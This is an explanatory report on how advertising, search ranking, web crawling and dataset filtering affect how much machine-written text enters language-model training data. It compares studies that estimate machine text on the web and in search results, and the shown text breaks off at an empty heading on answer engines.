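# How search and recommendation incentives shape the human and machine-written mix of future training data

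## How a web page comes to be paid for, ranked, collected and used in training

Large language models learn to produce text from enormous collections of existing text, most of which comes from the public web. People write many of those web pages, but language models now write a growing number. Machine text, meaning text that a language model wrote wholly or mainly, can therefore become training data for the next model. Whether it does depends on parties with different interests. Publishers want visitors, and search engines and social media platforms choose what those visitors see. Advertisers pay for many of the pages. Crawlers copy pages in bulk, and dataset builders select from the copies what a model will train on. The quality of training data is the business of the dataset builders alone, and the other parties affect it as a by-product.

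To see how payment, ranking, collection and training connect, suppose a company runs a household advice website and publishes an article on how to descale a kettle.

### Who pays for the page

The article costs the company either a freelance writer's fee or the price of running a language model plus a few minutes of an editor's time. The company could earn that back from subscriptions or from commissions on kettles, but a free advice site often relies on display advertising, the ads that appear beside the text. The judge in the U.S. Department of Justice's case over Google's advertising technology called digital ads the "lifeblood of the Internet", according to *The anti-trust tides have turned* (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Google says that site owners who use its AdSense service paste code into their sites to open spaces for ads. Advertisers then bid for those spaces in a real-time auction,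 and Google bills the winners and pays the owner. Depending on the type of ad, Google pays by the click or by the impression, which a Justice Department filing in the same case defines as one ad shown to one user on one occasion.

A page breaks even when its visits, multiplied by the income per visit, equal what it cost to make. If a site earns one cent per visit (an invented figure, like the others in this example), an article about kettles that cost $60 needs 6,000 visits to break even, while one that cost six cents needs six. The publisher could also spend the $60 on a thousand six-cent articles and break even if one of them drew 6,000 visits and the other 999 got no visits.

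### How visitors find it

Visits come mostly from ranking systems, the software that selects which pages or posts a user sees and in what order. Google's guide to how Search works divides the process into crawling, indexing and serving. A crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically, discovers the kettle article by following a link from a page it already knows or from a sitemap, a list of addresses that the site owner submits. Google then analyses the text, groups the article with pages of similar content, picks one page to represent the group, and may store the result in its index. When someone types a query, Google searches the index and orders the matches by hundreds of factors, including the searcher's language and location. A page can drop out at any stage, and Google does not guarantee that it will crawl, index or serve any page. Google does not accept payment for a higher rank,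 so a publisher who wants one has to work on the page and its links instead, which is called search engine optimisation.

Links matter because of PageRank, the method with which Google started. A page counts for more when well-linked pages link to it. The usual way to picture this is a surfer who clicks links at random forever and now and then jumps to a random page; a page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there. In its standard form:

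PageRank of page p = (1 − d)/N + d × (the sum, over every page q that links to p, of q's PageRank divided by the number of links on q)

N is the number of pages, and d, usually 0.85, is the chance that the surfer follows a link instead of jumping. Each page splits its score among the pages it links to. If a national newspaper's page has two hundred times the score of a hobby blog's and both carry the same number of links, a link from the newspaper adds two hundred times as much to the kettle article's score.

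The resulting scores are very unequal. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) computed PageRank for whole sites instead of single pages. The top group of about 900 sites, including WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, had 4.2% of the pages with enough text to analyse but 30.2% of the PageRank. Google writes in its guide to its ranking systems that PageRank has changed a great deal since the company launched but is still part of the core system.

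Recommendation feeds, such as those on TikTok, YouTube or Facebook, work without a search query. The software uses the past behaviour of the user and of similar users to predict how likely the user is to click on each item, reply to it or spend a long time looking at it, and uses those predictions to choose what to show. An item can do well without inbound links, and some platforms pay its creator directly from advertising income.

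An answer engine, such as ChatGPT with search or Google's AI Overviews, retrieves web pages and writes an answer from them, so the person who asked about the kettle may never open the article. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, point out that publishers tolerated and even encouraged search crawlers because search sent them traffic, but they see no comparable exchange with language model providers.

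### How the page reaches a dataset

Other crawlers copy the article for other purposes. The best known belongs to Common Crawl, a small California non-profit that has archived web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, notes that more than 80% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from Common Crawl. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also run their own crawlers, which outsiders know less about.

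Common Crawl cannot copy everything, and Sebastian Nagel, an engineer there, explained how it chooses pages in a reply to Stegrell (2023) in *Mixture of questions*, a thread on the organisation's mailing list. Addresses come from links on public pages and from sitemaps, and each site's harmonic centrality determines how many of its pages the crawler samples. Harmonic centrality is another link score. It is the sum, over every other site on the web, of one divided by the number of link steps from that site to the one being scored. A site with two others one step away and four others two steps away scores 2 × 1 + 4 × ½ = 4. Common Crawl describes on its blog how one search marketer turned to these scores to explain why AI systems recommend certain sites so often.

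As Baack stresses, the archive contains too much junk to use directly. Dataset builders sort it by language, remove duplicates, apply simple rules, and often run a quality classifier, a model that scores pages, to select the best. *Craw4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025) reports that they often discard more than 90% of the raw data. One small case shows how few copied pages may be kept. During 2025, Common Crawl captured 53 pages from a maze made by Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI crawlers in endless junk pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a search for 36 of those pages in FineWeb, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl. The search found one maze page among more than 443 million documents.

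### What training does with it

If the kettle article survives, it goes into pretraining. As Barolo (2026) describes in *From Tokens To Agents*, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a stretch of text. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the real next token, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the penalty smaller. If the article continues "fill the kettle with water and" with "vinegar", and the model gave "vinegar" a probability of 0.4, the penalty is 0.92. At a probability of 0.6, it would be 0.51. A single article barely changes such a probability, but thousands with the same phrasing change it a good deal, which is why the mix of the corpus matters more than any one page.

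A model fresh from pretraining continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers post-train it. They first train it on example requests with good answers. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, used about 13,000 examples written by people, and models today often use millions. Developers then collect judgments of which of several answers is better, train a second model to predict those judgments, and adjust the language model towards answers that score well. Much of the post-training material is machine text, because developers deliberately use language models to write examples and judge answers. They know which text they added this way, but nobody has labelled the machine text that comes in through the web.

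A change in what search engines reward this year will show up in models later, because the whole process takes time. Barolo gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 with training data that ended in September 2024. Older pages also remain in the data alongside newer ones.

### Four shares that are easy to confuse

The share of the web that is machine text can be measured in at least four ways, depending on which pages one counts. The flow share is the proportion of newly published pages that is machine text. The stock share is the same proportion for all pages now online. The exposure share is the proportion of machine text in what people or AI systems are shown, such as the top ten search results. The corpus share is the proportion of a training dataset, after filtering, that is machine text nobody put there on purpose.

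Suppose a hypothetical web has 100 pages. Machines wrote 8 of the 80 old pages and 12 of the 20 that went online this year. One search query accounts for all the traffic, and its top ten results include one machine-written page. A crawler copies 50 pages, 12 of them machine-written, and a dataset builder keeps 25 of those 50, one of them machine-written.

| Share | Pages counted | Machine text among them | Result |
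|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 20 new pages | 12 | 60% |
| Stock | 100 pages online | 20 | 20% |
| Exposure | 10 top results | 1 | 10% |
| Corpus | 25 pages kept | 1 | 4% |

All four figures describe the same web in the same year. A report that most new pages are machine text and a report that searchers hardly see any could both be right. The corpus share does not have to be the smallest of the four. If the builder uses a classifier that scores smooth, tidy prose highly, so that ten of the twelve copied machine pages are among the 25 kept, the corpus share becomes 40%, twice the stock share, without any change to the web.

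The shares also move at different speeds, so the stock share can rise while the flow share stays flat. If another 20 pages are published next year with the same 60% flow share, and no page disappears, the stock share rises from 20% to about 27% (32 of 120 pages). A dataset that pools many years of crawls will tend to lag behind both shares, because it contains so much text from before language models were common.

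Exposure is the hardest of the four to measure. Counting the top ten results gives the first and the tenth equal weight, though the first gets far more clicks. Visokay and colleagues measure exposure with PageRank, which estimates how likely someone following links at random is to reach a page. This only loosely reflects what a person with a question would see. Their "AI-generated text" also includes pages that a model only revised, so it is a broader category than machine text as defined here.

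### Two routes from ranking to training data

Ranking can change a future corpus by changing what is worth publishing, which we can call the publishing route. If the search engine in the invented web stops sending visitors to machine pages, their publishers lose money even at a cost of six cents a page, and next year they might publish four pages instead of twelve. With eight human pages as before, the flow share falls from 60% to a third. If instead human writers lose their visitors and publish four pages rather than eight, while the machine pages stay at twelve, the flow share rises to 75%. Because the publishing route acts at the start of the chain, it affects every dataset that draws on the web, whoever builds it.

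The selection route works on pages that already exist. Ranking affects which of these pages people come across, and therefore which they link to. Links raise a site's centrality, and Common Crawl copies more pages from sites with higher centrality. Ranking can also affect filtering when the filter relies on popularity, since people upvote only pages they have seen. Baack describes how EleutherAI, a research group, built its dataset Pile-CC with a classifier that used pages Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times as its model of good text.

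The selection route is the less certain of the two. It is reasonable to infer that a high rank brings a page more links, but the effect of ranking on collection is hard to isolate because links raise both a page's position in Google's results and its site's quota at Common Crawl. Well-ranked pages would therefore be well collected even if no one ever linked to something they had found through a search. Common Crawl can also collect pages that Google has demoted, because it takes its addresses from links and sitemaps, and a page far down Google's results can still appear in both.

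### What was there before ChatGPT

Pages that existed only to catch search traffic were already an old problem when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Content farms, sites that publish many cheap pages to earn money from visits, links or advertisements, had employed human writers for years. Google announced its Panda system in 2011 to favour original, high-quality content and its Penguin system in 2012 to counter link spam. In 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, it introduced its "helpful content" system to target pages made primarily to gain search engine traffic. Machine translation had also been filling the web with pages, since a publisher could use it to turn one article into ten languages the same day.

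Such publishers used to have to either pay writers or accept text that was copied, stitched together or badly translated. A program can match copied text against its source, and garbled text drives readers away and often fails the simple rules that dataset builders apply, such as keeping only lines that end in a punctuation mark. Publishers mostly no longer face that choice, because a language model can write a thousand kettle articles in clean sentences, each worded differently, for less than a freelancer charges for one. All of them pass exact-duplicate checks and punctuation rules. Checking whether the advice is correct, and whether it adds anything to the kettle articles already online, takes far more work.

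## How much of the web is machine-written

Current estimates of the machine-written share of the web range from a tenth to a half. They differ mainly because some researchers counted everything online and others counted only new pages. All of the estimates are far below the forecast in a 2022 Europol report, which expected AI to generate 90% of online content by 2026 (cited in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, 2025).

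Four studies sampled the web at large. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 23.6% of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot contained text that a language model had written or edited. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, flagged 10% of the English pages in the July 2026 snapshot, but more than a third of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked only at newly published websites and classed about 35% of them as machine-written or machine-assisted by mid-2025. The highest estimate, about 50% of new English articles, comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026) by the marketing agency Graphite, which found that the share had hardly changed since early 2025.

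| Study | Source of the pages | Unit | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 71 Common Crawl snapshots, 2019 to August 2026, all languages, 5.1 million pages | Page with at least 500 characters of main text | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars on English pages; corrected for error | 23.6% of stock |
| Pew Research Center | 49 Common Crawl snapshots, 2021 to July 2026, 10,000 English pages from each | Any page, whole body text | Open Pangram, uncorrected | 10% of stock; 35% of dated pages since ChatGPT |
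| Dolezal and colleagues | Internet Archive, 33 monthly samples, August 2022 to May 2025 | One English page per site, longest paragraph, at least 100 words | Pangram v3, uncorrected | About 35% of flow |
| Graphite | Common Crawl, 55,400 pages dated January 2020 to March 2026 | English article of at least 100 words | Average of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | About 50% of flow |

All four rely at least partly on detectors from one company, Pangram, so any agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. Pangram sells one detector and has released a smaller one, Open Pangram, that anyone can download. The company trained both on labelled examples of human and machine text. Binoculars instead measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, and needs no labelled examples.

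### New pages, old pages and articles

The figures of 10% and 23.6% are stock shares, which are lower because they include pages from before ChatGPT, while Dolezal and colleagues and Graphite measured flow shares, which cover only new pages. The two flow shares differ partly because the studies treat sites with many pages differently. Dolezal and colleagues sampled the Internet Archive's index using a method adapted from *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2025). They allowed at most one page per host (roughly, per website), so a content farm with a hundred thousand articles counts only once. Graphite set no such limit, so a farm's weight in its sample depends on how many of the farm's pages Common Crawl copied. Graphite also kept only pages with the standard markup for articles, which leaves out most shop listings and company home pages. Finally,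 Dolezal and colleagues treated a page as new when the Internet Archive first copied it. Some of those pages had probably been online for years, which would lower the study's figure.

How much machine involvement a study requires seems to matter less. Graphite's share is the highest, even though it counted an article only when most of it looked machine-written or machine-assisted, while the other three studies also included pages with lighter editing. Mixed labels were rare in Graphite's sample. GPTZero labeled 6.4% of articles mixed, and Pangram found machine-assisted text in 1.9%. But Graphite did not test how well the detectors handle machine drafts that a person has reworked, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* points out that many articles are now of this kind.

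Pew Research Center's 35% for dated pages is better compared with Graphite's series than with the 35% that Dolezal and colleagues found, which Pew cites as a comparison but which measures something different. Pew's figure covers everything published since November 2022 that was still online in July 2026, including pages from the first months, when machine text was scarce. Graphite's series reached 35.9% twelve months after ChatGPT's release and 48% after twenty-four, then stayed near 50%. If publishers had put out equal numbers of articles every month, that series would average about 39% over Pew's period. Pew and Graphite therefore nearly agree about dated pages, many of which are presumably articles. Only 10% to 15% of the pages in Pew's samples carry a date.

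### Correcting for detector error

A detector flags some human pages, and the proportion it wrongly flags is its false positive rate. It also misses some machine pages, and the proportion it catches is its sensitivity. The flagged share is therefore the true share times the sensitivity, plus the human share times the false positive rate. Rearranged, this gives what statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

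true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of pages and has a false positive rate of 1%, roughly as in Pew's study. If it catches 90% of machine pages, the true share is (10 − 1)/(90 − 1), or about 10%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. If it catches only 40%, the true share is (10 − 1)/(40 − 1), or about 23%. Some detectors do perform that poorly, as Open Pangram did when it caught 36% of the machine texts in the non-English benchmark that Visokay and colleagues used.

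For Graphite's articles, the correction leaves a flagged share of 50% almost unchanged because the agency's three detectors have low error rates. They wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT. Graphite also had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 write 2,000 articles each, and the detectors missed between 0.07% and 2% of these on average.

Visokay and colleagues needed a more elaborate correction because Open Pangram's error rates vary between kinds of page. They treated every flag in the 30 snapshots from before 2022 as a mistake, and found that the detector had flagged 4.5% of English-only pages but 28.5% of pages in English and another language. They suspect that site templates triggered these flags. As a check, they ran the commercial detector Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open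 Pangram had flagged. They estimated Open Pangram's sensitivity from collections of text of known origin. They then used a statistical model to estimate the true share of machine-written pages for each combination of language, length, domain type and PageRank level, and weighted the results by the number of pages in each.

The estimate's main weakness is uncertainty about how the detectors' error rates changed after 2021. Old pages can't be used to measure whether Open Pangram produces more false positives on the web of 2026, which has newer templates and subjects. The researchers assumed that its error rates shifted once, after the last of the old snapshots, and then stayed constant. Under that assumption, their estimate stays between 22.3% and 24.2% when they vary the other settings. With no shift, it rises to 27.7%. When they let the false positive rate change from one snapshot to the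 next in a small pilot, the estimate ranged from 9% to 22%. The published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% therefore greatly understates the real uncertainty.

The second detector, Binoculars, doesn't help here. It caught between 34% and 73% of the machine-involved English text in the benchmarks, but it flags only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flags in the latest snapshots. Either Binoculars now misses almost all the machine text on the web, or many of Open Pangram's flags are wrong. The statistical model favours the first explanation and gives Binoculars very little weight, so in practice the 23.6% figure depends on one detector.

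### Why one detector gave 10% and 32.8%

Pew flagged 10% of English pages as machine-written, while Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for pages in English only. These results should match, because both studies ran Open Pangram on Common Crawl pages from the summer of 2026.

Correcting for missed text explains little of the gap between Pew's 10% and the 32.8% from Visokay and colleagues. For the correction to raise 10% to 32.8%, the detector would have to catch just 28% of machine-written pages. Yet it flagged 35% of Pew's recent dated pages, close to the 39% that Graphite's series would predict, so it can hardly be missing seven in ten of the machine-written pages in that group. The calibration results in the appendix by Visokay and colleagues imply that their model estimates that Open Pangram catches at least 93% of machine-written English pages in recent snapshots. Their flagged share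 must therefore have been around 30% or more before any correction.

A larger part of the gap comes from the choice of pages. Visokay and colleagues required 500 characters of main text, which rules out login screens and pages that are mostly menus. Pew had no such rule. About 58% of Common Crawl's captures meet the requirement. If the detector flagged none of the rest, the 32.8% of eligible pages it flagged would be 19% of all pages.

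Pew Research Center also ran the detector on all the text in the body of each page, including navigation and footers, which Visokay and colleagues removed first. A short machine-written article in the middle of a long human-written menu would probably score lower than the article alone. Pew counted a page as machine-written if it scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, a cut-off it chose to match the commercial detector Pangram 3.3. With that cut-off, Pew flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, while Visokay and colleagues flagged 4.5% of old English-only pages. A procedure that wrongly flags fewer human-written pages usually misses more machine-written ones.

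Language may account for a few points of the difference. Pew describes its pages simply as English-language. If they included bilingual pages, for which Visokay and colleagues estimate 20.2%, the right comparison would be about 28% instead of 32.8%.

In their appendix, Visokay and colleagues estimate that Open Pangram would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English captures if nobody extracted the main text first. Pew's 10% lies below this range, although they write that the range "brackets" it, so three to nine points of the gap remain unexplained. Running both procedures on the same pages would settle the matter, but neither team reports doing so. For questions about training data, the higher figure has the better denominator, since dataset builders also discard pages with little text.

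### How newer models escape detectors

Both studies of the stock of web pages applied a fixed detector to pages written by successively newer models. A detector trained on text from older models may miss text from a new model that writes differently. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports that after OpenAI released GPT-5.4, the Pangram detector flagged only 34% of the model's outputs, although it was near-perfect on those of older models. When Pangram released version 3.3, the company acknowledged that its detector had been labelling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human.

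Edited text is even harder to detect. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested the detector Pangram on scientific abstracts that language models had rewritten. Pangram labelled 26.5% of the rewritten abstracts in the social sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences as fully human, with large differences between model versions. It wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts. Accuracy also varied by model when language models were used as detectors. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), it averaged 80% on text from Llama 3.3 70B but 72.8% on text from the newer Claude Opus 4.7.

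Detectors did much better in other recent tests. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero caught all 200 texts by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), the updated Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7% of fully machine-written documents, with no false positives. Detectors may miss a new model's text at first and catch it after the company retrains them, which would explain the mixed results.

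A downloaded copy of Open Pangram gets no such updates. Its training examples included text from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released in 2025. Most of the direct evidence on newer models concerns related commercial detectors, but the open version probably misses a growing share of machine-written text as later models produce more of it. Both stock estimates would then be increasingly too low. Visokay and colleagues allow sensitivity to shift once, which does not account for a steady decline.

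If detectors missed a growing share of machine-written articles, a rise in machine writing could look flat. For example, if the machine-written share of new articles rose from 50% to 60% while the share of those articles that detectors caught fell from 98% to 82%, the flagged share would stay at 49%. This probably did not affect Graphite's results, because its detectors missed at most 4.9% of the articles by any of the three models it tried, but it remains possible for models it did not try.

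### Whether a flat flow fits a faster-growing stock

Graphite found that the machine-written share of new articles stopped rising in early 2025, and suspects that publishers held back because such articles do badly in search. Visokay and colleagues found that the machine-written share of the existing web began growing faster at about the same time. It rose by 8.1 percentage points a year between January 2025 and August 2026, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

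A simple equation connects the two quantities. Let s be the stock share, f the flow share, and d the page turnover, meaning the number of new pages in a year as a fraction of all pages online. If the web stays the same size, new pages add machine text at a rate of d × f, and the pages they replace remove it at a rate of d × s:

ds/dt = d(f − s)

If turnover and the flow share stay constant, the stock share moves towards the flow share more slowly as it gets closer. With a flow share (f) of 50% and turnover (d) of 0.35, a stock share of 16% grows by about 12 percentage points a year, but one of 33% grows by only 6.

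Estimates of turnover vary widely. Filecoin Foundation's *The Web Isn't Forever* gives the average web address a half-life of two years, which implies a loss rate of ln 2 ÷ 2, or about 0.35 a year. An earlier Pew figure, cited in *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026), implies a rate of only about 0.05 a year, since 38% of the pages that existed in 2013 had gone by October 2023. At the lower rate, the stock share could not grow by more than 5 points a year even if machines wrote every new page. The web may be gaining new pages faster than it loses old ones, in which case the rate of loss understates d.

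The fairest test uses English pages, because Graphite sampled only English. Start the stock share just under 3% in February 2023, as Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages. Let the flow share follow Graphite's figures, rising in a straight line between the published points and staying at 50% from January 2025. The equation then gives these results:

| | Growth, February 2023 to January 2025 | Growth, January 2025 to August 2026 | Stock share, August 2026 |
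|---|---|---|---|
| Equation with d = 0.20 | 5.3 points a year | 6.3 points a year | 23% |
| Equation with d = 0.35 | 8.3 points a year | 8.3 points a year | 32% |
| Visokay and colleagues, English-only | 6.7 points a year | 10.8 points a year | 32.8% |

With a two-year half-life, the equation gives almost exactly the right stock share, but growth does not speed up. Slower turnover produces some acceleration, because the flow share was still rising during the first period, but it makes the stock share far too low. The rise in the flow share before 2025 therefore explains part of the faster growth, but a flat flow share with steady turnover does not explain the rest.

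Nobody has published a flow share for all languages together, but the equation can be solved for one. With d at 0.35, growth of 4.6 and then 8.1 percentage points a year would require an average flow share of about 20% in the first period and 41% in the second.

Pew's half-yearly figures also show acceleration. The flagged share of .com pages rose from 1.6% in the first half of 2023 to 5.5% in the first half of 2025, or about 1.9 points a year, and then rose 3.9 points in the following year. But both studies used Open Pangram, so a growing number of false positives would affect both, which makes the Pew figures weaker evidence than they appear. When Visokay and colleagues let the false positive rate drift freely in a pilot, the late rise in flags was attributed to false positives and the estimated stock share fell.

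There is little sign of faster turnover, which would also explain the acceleration. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that about 33% of the pages in the snapshot were at addresses its crawler had never visited before. The figure was 23% in *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) and 28% in *August 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025). These numbers vary too much to show a trend, and an address that is new to Common Crawl may have been online for years.

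The equation also assumes that pages change only by replacement. But a company can rewrite its ten-year-old "about us" page with a chatbot, and Visokay and colleagues would count it as machine text. Such rewriting raises the stock share without adding new pages.

The two studies probably differ mainly because articles levelled off while other kinds of page did not. Visokay and colleagues attribute 78.8% of the growth since December 2021 to the two least central groups of sites, those of small businesses, local organisations and individuals. A roofing contractor's list of services would rarely qualify for Graphite's sample of dated articles. Both studies can be right if machine text is still spreading among pages like that, but no one has yet measured the machine-written share of new pages outside articles.

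### Where the machine text is

Machine text is least common on the sites that other sites link to most. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank and estimated that the share of machine text rises with each tier, from 11.6% in the most central to 27.5% in the least central. The differences remained when they compared pages of similar language, length and domain type.

An estimated 32.8% of English-only pages are machine-written, compared with 17.0% of pages with no English. The gap was less than one percentage point in February 2023. Its present size is uncertain because the non-English estimate relies on a single detector that works badly outside English, and ranges from 13.3% to 18.4% depending on the assumptions. The machine-written share is about twice as high among pages of 300 words or more as among pages under 150 words.

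The type of domain makes a bigger difference than language. Both studies of the stock put commercial addresses well ahead of universities and government:

| Domain | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026, all languages | Pew, first half of 2026, English |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

None of these figures covers social media posts and comments, except those on public pages. Common Crawl does not reach content behind logins, and detectors are unreliable on very short text.

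Visokay and colleagues also planned to estimate a PageRank-weighted exposure share, but they report no result. A rough calculation from their published figures puts it between 16% and 21%, which is below the stock share of 23.6%, but not dramatically. The most central tier holds 30.2% of the PageRank and has a machine share of 11.6%. The next tier holds 10.1% and has a machine share of 13.2%, and the least central holds 21.3% and has a machine share of 27.5%. The three tiers in between hold the remaining 38.4%, and their machine shares must lie between 13.2% and 27.5%.

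## Whether search engines show machine text less often

About half of new English articles are machine-written, but Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* put the share among articles in Google's results at 14% in June 2025. Most of the difference probably comes from the age of the pages rather than from Google keeping machine text out, because Google's results consist largely of pages older than ChatGPT.

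### Machine articles in Google's results

Graphite collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in ten subject categories. It kept the English articles and list articles and ran them through Surfer, a commercial detector. An article counted as machine-written if Surfer attributed more than half of its text to a model. Machine-written articles held only 7% of first places and were more common than average below tenth place.

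The share of machine-written articles may fall more steeply toward the top of search results than the uncorrected figures show. In Graphite's tests, Surfer wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of machine-written ones. Correcting for these errors with the Rogan–Gladen method lowers the overall share from 14% to about 10% and the first-place share from 7% to about 3%. The correction assumes that Surfer's error rates are the same for high-ranking pages as for others.

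Graphite also took search terms whose results included both human and machine-written articles, picked one of each at random, and compared their positions. The human articles tended to rank higher, and a difference like that would arise by chance less than once in a million times. But Graphite doesn't report how many places separated the two, and in a sample this large even a small gap can be statistically significant.

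Page age may affect how often Google shows machine text. In *How Long Does It Take to Rank in Google?*, Stox (2025) looked up when the crawler of Ahrefs, which sells search marketing software, first saw the top ten pages for 1.3 million random search terms. As of May 2025, 72.9% of the pages were more than three years old, so they predated ChatGPT, and 13.7% were less than a year old.

Suppose Google took no account of who wrote a page, so that the results for each age group contained the same mix as publishers had produced at the time. Going by Graphite's series for new articles, machine text averaged roughly 47% in the year to May 2025 and 19% in the two years before that. The expected share of machine text in the results would be:

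72.9% × 0 + 13.4% × 19% + 13.7% × 47% ≈ 9%

Graphite's corrected figure is about 10%. The match is rough, because Stox counted pages of every kind and only the top ten results, and an old URL can hold new text. Still, a search engine that ignored authorship would have shown about as little machine text as Google did. Age could also explain some of the trend across ranking positions, since Stox found that older pages rank higher and that the average first-place page is five years old.

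If machine articles make up a low share of Google's results mainly because they are newer, that share will rise as the articles from 2023 and 2024 age. If Google kept ranking pages as it does now and half of new articles were still machine-written, the machine share of results would climb towards 50%.

### A gentler slope in 2026

A year after Graphite's audit, *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* (Law, 2026) reported on a larger set of pages for Ahrefs. The 331,000 pages are three separate samples. About 150,000 came from the top ten results of 100,000 searches in June 2026. About 100,000 came from Ahrefs' own crawl, one per domain, to test whether Google had indexed them. The remaining 81,000 or so were pages for which Ahrefs could track impressions (appearances in someone's search results) over time.

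| Machine text on the page, by Ahrefs' detector | Share of first places | Share of tenth places | Found in Google's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 55.9% | 51.1% | 49.3% |
| 20% to 50% | 27.5% | 27.7% | 43.4% |
| 50% to 80% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 40.7% |
| 80% or more | 8.4% | 11.7% | 40.3% |

Pages with little machine text do slightly better on every measure. Those with under 50% machine text also received two to three times as many impressions as the rest. Law saw no sudden drop in impressions for heavily machine-written pages and concludes that Google reacts to poor quality, which often accompanies machine writing.

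The indexing figures fit that reading better than they fit a filter for machine text. A filter should lower the indexing rate most for pages that are almost entirely machine-written. But about two-thirds of the fall comes between pages with under 20% machine text and those with 20% to 50%, and the rate hardly changes above 50%. The rates are minimums, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Results Still Rank Heavily AI-Flagged Pages*. Ahrefs counted a page as indexed if it ranked for a search term, had an impression since January 2026, or appeared in a search for its exact address, but an indexed page can fail all three tests.

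Ahrefs used its own detector and doesn't report its error rates. The scores look too high. A median of 17.1% machine text for first-place pages is hard to believe if most top-ranking pages are still as old as Stox found. If the detector wrongly flags old human pages, it does so about equally often at every position, and the real slope is steeper than the measured one, from 8.4% to 11.7%.

Ahrefs had found an even weaker relationship between machine text and search position in 2025. Search Engine Journal reports a correlation of 0.011, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. That study covered the top twenty results and grouped its pages differently, so the change from 2025 to 2026 doesn't show that Google became stricter.

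Trends within Google's results are equally hard to interpret. Graphite's *AI Content & Search*, an audit from 2024, found 12% of articles to be mostly machine text. But it used a different detector and dropped about 40% of the pages because the detector gave no clear result for them, so the rise to 14% means little. Originality.ai, which makes that detector, tracks the top twenty results for 500 popular search terms in *Amount of AI Content in Google Search Results*. The share it classified as machine text rose from 10.2% in late March 2024 to 19.1% in January 2025, and the page's Hindi edition, *Google खोज परिणामों में AI सामग्री की मात्रा*, gives 17.3% for September 2025. Most of the increase, from 11.5% to 18.0%, came between two readings five weeks apart in September and October 2024. Pages accumulate more slowly than that, so part of the jump may come from a change in the detector or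 the sample.

All these figures for Google come from companies with a commercial interest in the findings: Graphite advises clients on search, Ahrefs sells search tools and a detector, and Originality.ai sells a detector. All three benefit from a finding that machine text alone isn't enough and that publishers should pay for expertise or better tools. This doesn't justify discarding the figures, but there is no academic audit of machine text in Google's rankings to check them against.

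### Bing

*DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) audited Bing by submitting the titles of 10,000 how-to articles between February and August 2025 and collecting the top twenty results for each. It classified whole websites instead of single pages, and counted a site as machine-dominated if its prose was mostly machine text. For 43.8% of the searches, at least one of the top ten results led to such a site.

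Machine-dominated sites had a median rank of 12.0, against 11.0 for other sites, and the averages were closer, at 11.7 and 11.2. If results were placed at random among the twenty positions, a site's expected average would be 10.5. Sites of both kinds appeared in the results about six times each. But the researchers could only classify sites with at least 15 usable pages, which left 18,169 of the 59,046 sites they had found, so small sites are mostly missing from the comparison.

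Whether Bing shows a higher share of machine text than the web contains depends on the dates of the sites used for comparison. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (He, Govindan and Madhyastha, 2025), an earlier version of the work, found that 10.0% of the sites in Bing's results were machine-dominated, compared with 4.3% of sites from Common Crawl. The researchers took this as a sign that search brings up more such sites than random sampling does. But the Common Crawl sample covered 2020 to 2025 and included 1,315 sites that the crawler had last visited before ChatGPT existed. Among sites it first visited in 2024 or 2025, the share was 10.1%, almost the same as in Bing.

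The later paper classed 13.6% of sites in Bing's results as machine-dominated, compared with 7.3% in Common Crawl, and the researchers suggest that the sampling dates explain the gap. Bing's figure looks low next to the 25.0% for sites that Common Crawl first captured in the first half of 2025. Neither comparison is fair, because Bing's results mix old and new sites. A proper test would compare them with everything that was online in mid-2025.

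### What answer engines cite

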